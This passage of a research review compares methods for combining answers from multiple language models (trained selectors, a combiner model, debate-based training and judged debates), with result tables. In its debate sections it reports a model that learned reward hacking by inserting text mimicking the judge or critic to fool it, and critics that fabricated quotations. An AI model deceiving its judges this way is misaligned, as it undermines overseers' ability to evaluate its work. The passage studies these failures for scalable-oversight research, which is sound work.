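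- scores for the quality of the reasoning, which Mistral gives when told to act as a strict logic teacher
- the model's stated confidence and the average log-probability of its answer's tokens
- which model wrote the answer, and how accurate that model was on each test's training questions

The selector turns these into a probability that each answer is right and picks the highest. The best version was a graph attention network, a neural network that links similar answers and lets them affect one another's scores. Kallem used about 3,200 questions with known answers to develop the selector and 800 others to test it:

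| Method | GSM8K | ARC-Challenge | HellaSwag | TruthfulQA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 57.8% | 38.7% | 70.1% | 42.3% | 52.2% |
| Best single model for each test | 62.5% | 41.8% | 73.2% | 45.1% | 55.6% |
| Trained selector | 68.2% | 46.7% | 76.0% | 50.1% | 60.3% |

To find out which features mattered, Kallem removed them in groups from a version built from decision trees. Removing the group that contained confidence lowered accuracy by 3.8 points, from 59.1% to 55.3%. But that group also contained each model's identity and past accuracy, which are useful even without confidence. Always using the best model for each test beat the majority vote by 3.4 points, almost as much as the 3.8-point loss. Confidence may therefore have added very little.

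The results of removing features are also noisy. A selector scored 56.2% with only the features for similarity in meaning, but 55.3% when it also had the features for wording and reasoning quality.

Other details also give reason to distrust the exact figures. The best model scored only 41.8% on ARC-Challenge, while a majority vote among similar models scored 83.9% on ARC questions in Agrawal and colleagues' experiments. TruthfulQA has 817 questions, but Kallem reports sampling 1,000. In one worked example, two models give the truthful answer and a larger group repeats a myth, which is impossible with only three models.

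Without labels, a selector has less information to use. Sakai and colleagues found that five versions of their confidence signal corrected different mistakes by the majority. On 100 questions, they ran two versions and kept the result with the clearer winner. This got three more questions right than a majority vote did, but no more than the best version alone. Using the answer key to pick the version for each question would have gained six, so a selector trained on labels might have had some room to improve.

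### A model that writes a combined answer

A selector can only choose an answer that some model has already given. In *The Majority is not always right*, Zhao, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025) instead trained a model called AggLM to read eight solutions to a mathematics problem and write its own. They told it in the prompt that any, all or none of the solutions might be right, and asked it to combine their useful ideas into a corrected solution. During reinforcement learning, they gave AggLM the usual reward for a correct final answer.

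The researchers built AggLM by training Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, on about 40,000 problems with known answers. They called a set of eight solutions hard if its most common answer was wrong. On the 2025 AIME problems, the untrained model scored 44.9%. Training raised this to 46.1% with hard sets alone, 46.7% with every set, and 50.0% with all the hard sets plus half as many easy ones. The researchers argue that hard sets alone produce too few rewards, while too many easy sets give the model little practice at choosing a right answer that isn't the most common one.

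The table averages the results over four sets of 30 competition problems:

| Method | Solutions by Qwen3-1.7B | Solutions by Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| One solution | 33.0% | 57.8% |
| Majority vote among eight | 42.4% | 65.3% |
| Vote weighted by a trained reward model | 36.6% | 56.0% |
| Untrained Qwen3-1.7B combines the eight | 41.5% | 65.7% |
| AggLM combines the eight | 46.5% | 68.9% |
| At least one of the eight is right | 54.7% | 74.1% |

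AggLM beat the majority vote by about four points in both columns, although it was trained only on solutions from the smaller model. The untrained model did about as well as the vote, so the gain evidently came from the training. Extra training in mathematics doesn't explain the gain, because training the solving model on the same problems raised its accuracy on the 2025 AIME problems only from 35.7% to 37.2%.

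A trained judge can be less reliable than counting answers. The reward model, a 72-billion-parameter model built to score mathematics solutions, made the vote worse. It helped only on much weaker solutions, written by Qwen3-1.7B with its reasoning mode off, where it raised accuracy from 12.4% to 15.8%.

In one example, all eight solutions were wrong, with answers such as 15, 28 and 508, but AggLM derived the right answer, 510. Its reasoning included an expression of uncertainty that was missing from its final solution.

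AggLM gained most when the winning answer had few votes, but did only as well as the majority vote when most solutions agreed. A system could therefore use the vote share, a consistency-based confidence signal, to decide when to call AggLM. Zhao and colleagues did not test this, or compare AggLM with a confidence-weighted vote. They also took each set of eight solutions from a single model, so they did not test whether AggLM can settle disagreements among different models.

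### Learning from the outcome of debates

Agents can also train on the results of their own debates, using the majority's final answer in place of a known correct answer. *Multiagent Finetuning* (2025) trains agents to imitate responses that agree with the majority. *Self-Improvement of Language Models by Post-Training on Multi-Agent Debate* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2025) introduces multi-agent consensus alignment (MACA), which also uses the responses that disagree with the majority.

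Three copies of a model debate for two rounds, and the system sorts their final responses into majority and minority. Training then makes the model more likely to write the majority response $y^+$ and less likely to write the minority response $y^-$. One version minimises

$$L = -\ln \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\ln\frac{\pi(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_0(y^+ \mid x)} - \ln\frac{\pi(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_0(y^- \mid x)}\right]\right),$$

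where $x$ is the prompt, including the other agents' earlier responses, $\pi$ is the model in training and $\pi_0$ is the original model. As before, $\sigma$ is the logistic function, and $\beta$ is 0.1. The loss starts at 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the majority response and halves that of the minority response, it falls to 0.63.

The researchers used 1,500 training questions from each test, without their answers. These are the results for Llama-8B, with a majority vote after each debate:

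| Training | MATH | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.8% | 74.0% |
| Imitating majority responses | 34.1% | 66.3% |
| Preferring majority to minority responses | 59.7% | 81.9% |

In a separate comparison, training a model on labels from debates worked about as well as training it on true answers. The model scored 60.8% on MATH and 83.0% on GSM8K with debate labels, and 61.8% and 81.6% with true answers. Debating before the vote also seemed to produce better training data. Across four models and these two tests, training on debates raised the accuracy of single answers by an average of 13.3 points, compared with 5.7 points for similar training on votes taken before any debate.

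Part of the gain from training came from a limit of 256 tokens per response, which cut off many of the untrained models' answers. With the limit, training raised the accuracy of Qwen-2B, the smallest model, on MATH from 11.6% to 26.8%. Without the limit, and with the model at full numerical precision, training raised it only from 48.2% to 54.4%. On GSM8K, the gain was about 25 points in both setups.

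When most of the agents are wrong, the training label is wrong too. In one debate, three agents were asked how far a car can go on a 12-gallon tank if it uses 4 gallons per 100 miles. Two answered 48 miles, outvoting the third, which correctly answered 300. Training on that debate would teach the model to prefer the wrong answer. In a sample of 742 problems, 32% of the majority responses were wrong. MACA computes its labels before each round of training, so the agents cannot earn more reward during that round by drifting towards an easier consensus. This may help it avoid the collapse seen in some models trained only to agree.

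### Debaters who try to convince a judge

In the older kind of debate, proposed by Irving and colleagues, a judge makes the decision. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024), two copies of Llama-3-8B defended opposite answers to questions about a short story. The judge, GPT-4-Turbo, could see only the passages the debaters quoted. The researchers first trained the judge on people's verdicts from earlier debates, partly because its stated confidence was too high. They then rewarded each debater's speech with the confidence the judge was likely to place in that debater's side, so the method relies on an uncertainty signal from the judge.

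During training, the debaters' win rate against versions from other stages rose from 31% to 67%, and the judge's accuracy rose by four points. Across all stages, the judge was right 77% of the time after a debate, 75% after reading two separate one-sided cases, and 68% after hearing from only one side. The rebuttals apparently contributed little, because the judge was just as accurate after debates without them. The study has no majority-vote baseline.

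The judge in that experiment had an obvious reason to listen to the debaters, since only they could read the story. Kenton et al. (2024), in *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs*, found mixed results when the debaters had no such advantage over the judge.

*Debate Helps Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Huang and Li, 2025) trained the judges but not the debaters. Two copies of Qwen-14B argued over whether an answer was right. Four Qwen-7B models learned to judge from the transcripts and the true labels, and their average verdicts became the labels for training Qwen-14B. The trained model averaged 80.1% on four tests, compared with 79.3% when its labels came from a small model that had seen no debates and 81.0% when it trained on true labels. One of the four tests barely separates the methods, because every version scored between 48.8% and 50.8% on it, about what guessing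 would give. The results do not include a majority vote among the larger models' own answers.

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class to solve mathematics problems and to criticise solutions. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, read each solution and critique and voted eight times on whether the answer was right. If six of the eight votes accepted the answer, the solver's reward was 0.75 and the critic's was 0.25. The training did not use the correct answers.

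Without a critic, the solver learned to produce solutions that misled the judge. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell, and eventually nearly all of its solutions contained text made to look like it came from the judge or a critic. Accuracy peaked at 74.7% with a critic, 72.6% without one, and 77.3% with training on true answers. With a critic, accuracy also stayed near its peak, which matters because a developer without true answers would not know when to stop training.

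In early runs without a length limit, the critic won almost every time by writing long critiques. Kenton and colleagues therefore limited critiques to 150 words, and they think debate training without some such restriction would probably lead models to deceive the judge. When they weakened the judge, the critic often made up quotations from the solution. These experiments measure how well one solver learns, so they also have no majority-vote baseline.

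*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) tested critics without training them and found that they helped only when they were better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. According to a post on the same work, *When does debate help a weak judge?*, critics made judges reject more wrong answers without making them reject more right ones. The post reports that hearing a critic as well as the solver, rather than the solver alone, improved judges' results by about 11 points on logic puzzles with Gemini and Claude Opus models, and by 2.5 points on mathematics with one pair of Qwen models.

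### Comparisons on the same answers

A few experiments apply both approaches to the same questions, but none compares a trained selector or combiner with a vote weighted by calibrated confidence.

Samanta and colleagues compared two ways of picking good responses from 2,226 that their agents had written. Majority responses were right 68.0% of the time and minority responses 28.1%. When they sorted by the model's log-probabilities instead, high-confidence responses were right 51.5% of the time and low-confidence ones 33.2%. Agreement predicted correctness better and could separate responses on twice as many problems. However, the log-probabilities were uncalibrated, and agreement among copies of one model is itself close to a consistency-based confidence measure. The result is therefore more useful for choosing a signal than for deciding whether to train a judge or selector.

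*Correct but Unselectable* (2026) compares several ways of choosing from the same pools of answers, before and after applying its own method, CACC. One uses the log-probabilities that an 8-billion-parameter model gives to the options, and another uses Qwen3-32B, a general-purpose model, as the judge.

| How the system chooses | GPQA before | GPQA after | MMLU sample before | MMLU sample after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
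| Option log-probabilities, 8B model | 17.7% | 28.3% | 32.6% | 32.6% |
| Qwen3-32B as judge | 6.6% | 23.2% | 23.8% | 25.2% |

The log-probabilities did better than the much larger judge every time. On GPQA they also beat a majority vote, which scored 16.7% before and 19.7% after. All these scores are so low that the ranking might change with stronger models, and a judge trained for the task might have done better.

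Lang and colleagues also tried a confidence-based training method, which reinforces the larger model's own predictions where they conflict with the small model's labels. It averaged about 79.3%, the same as training without it and 0.8 points below the method with debates. Both methods train the larger model, so neither result shows how well a simple weighted vote would perform.

Scores from different papers cannot be ranked against each other because their baselines differ. On GSM8K, majority voting scored 57.8% in Kallem's experiments and 94.0% in those of Choi and colleagues, who used five copies of Qwen2.5-7B. Kallem's selector gained 10.4 points over majority voting, but no method could gain more than 6.0 points over the 94.0% baseline. A fair comparison would apply the selector and a log-odds vote to the same stored answers, and use the same labelled questions to train the selector and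 to calibrate the confidences for the vote.

### Five practical differences

| Method | Labelled questions | Access to weights | Cost per question | New topics | Wrong but persuasive answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence-weighted vote | None for raw scores, tens to hundreds for calibration | None, though some signals need token probabilities | One answer per agent, or about ten for consistency | Calibration can fail | Ignores arguments but can follow a confident mistake |
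| Trained selector | About 3,200 | None | One answer per agent, plus scoring | Untested | Might favour fluent reasoning |
| Trained combiner | About 40,000 | The combiner only | Eight solutions, plus about 4% more output | Tested only on mathematics | Reads arguments, but earns reward only for right answers |
| Training on debates | None | Every agent | One answer, or six for a debate | Some gains outside mathematics | Learns from wrong majorities |
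| Trained debaters or judges | None for debaters, though judges may need them | Whichever models learn | One answer, or a debate and a verdict | Mixed results | Rewards persuasion directly |

Calibration needs fewer labelled examples than a trained selector because it has fewer parameters to fit. Platt scaling fits two numbers per model, while Kallem's selector has to weigh hundreds of features. A hospital with 200 graded questions could calibrate three models but would probably struggle to train such a selector.

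**Access to weights.** A selector or combiner can work with closed models because it only needs their answers. Training on debates is harder to apply because the developer must be able to train every agent. This doesn't always require access to the weights, since Arnesen and colleagues trained GPT-4-Turbo through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. Kallem notes that a selector needs retraining when the underlying models change. A calibration map also needs retraining, but that takes fewer labels.

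**Computation per question.** On the 2025 AIME problems, eight solutions took about 85,000 tokens to write, and AggLM added about 3,200. This was more accurate than a majority vote among 16 solutions, which took about 170,000 tokens. Training on debates can move most of the computation to the training stage. After training, the solver of Kenton and colleagues can answer without a critic or a judge.

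**New topics.** Kallem trained and tested the selector on the same four sets of questions, and one of its inputs, each model's accuracy on the test in question, would not be available for a new subject. Samanta and colleagues also tested their agents on other subjects. After training on mathematics, Qwen-2B rose from 3.8% to 63.4% on CommonsenseQA and from 0.5% to 16.8% on GPQA. But guessing would score about 20% on CommonsenseQA and 25% on GPQA, so the untrained model must often have failed to give a readable answer. Llama-3B's rise from 53.0% to 64.0% on CommonsenseQA is better evidence that the training helped on other subjects.

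Arnesen and colleagues tested whether debating skills carried over to a different judge. The debaters that won most often with the trained judge also won most often with an untrained GPT-4o as judge, with a correlation of 0.98. For models trained to argue one side without an opponent, the correlation was only 0.51, which suggests they had learned tricks specific to one judge.

A confidence-weighted vote doesn't use the agents' arguments, so a persuasive but wrong argument can affect the result only if the agents debated before voting. Judges and combiners read the arguments, so they can notice mistakes, but a bad argument can also mislead them. Zhao and colleagues did not test AggLM on solutions written to deceive it.

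When true labels are available, asking a trained critic for its verdict may work better than having it persuade a weaker judge. Kenton and colleagues trained their critic both ways. It learned to classify solutions accurately when it gave the verdict itself, but improved slowly when it had to convince the judge of the truth.
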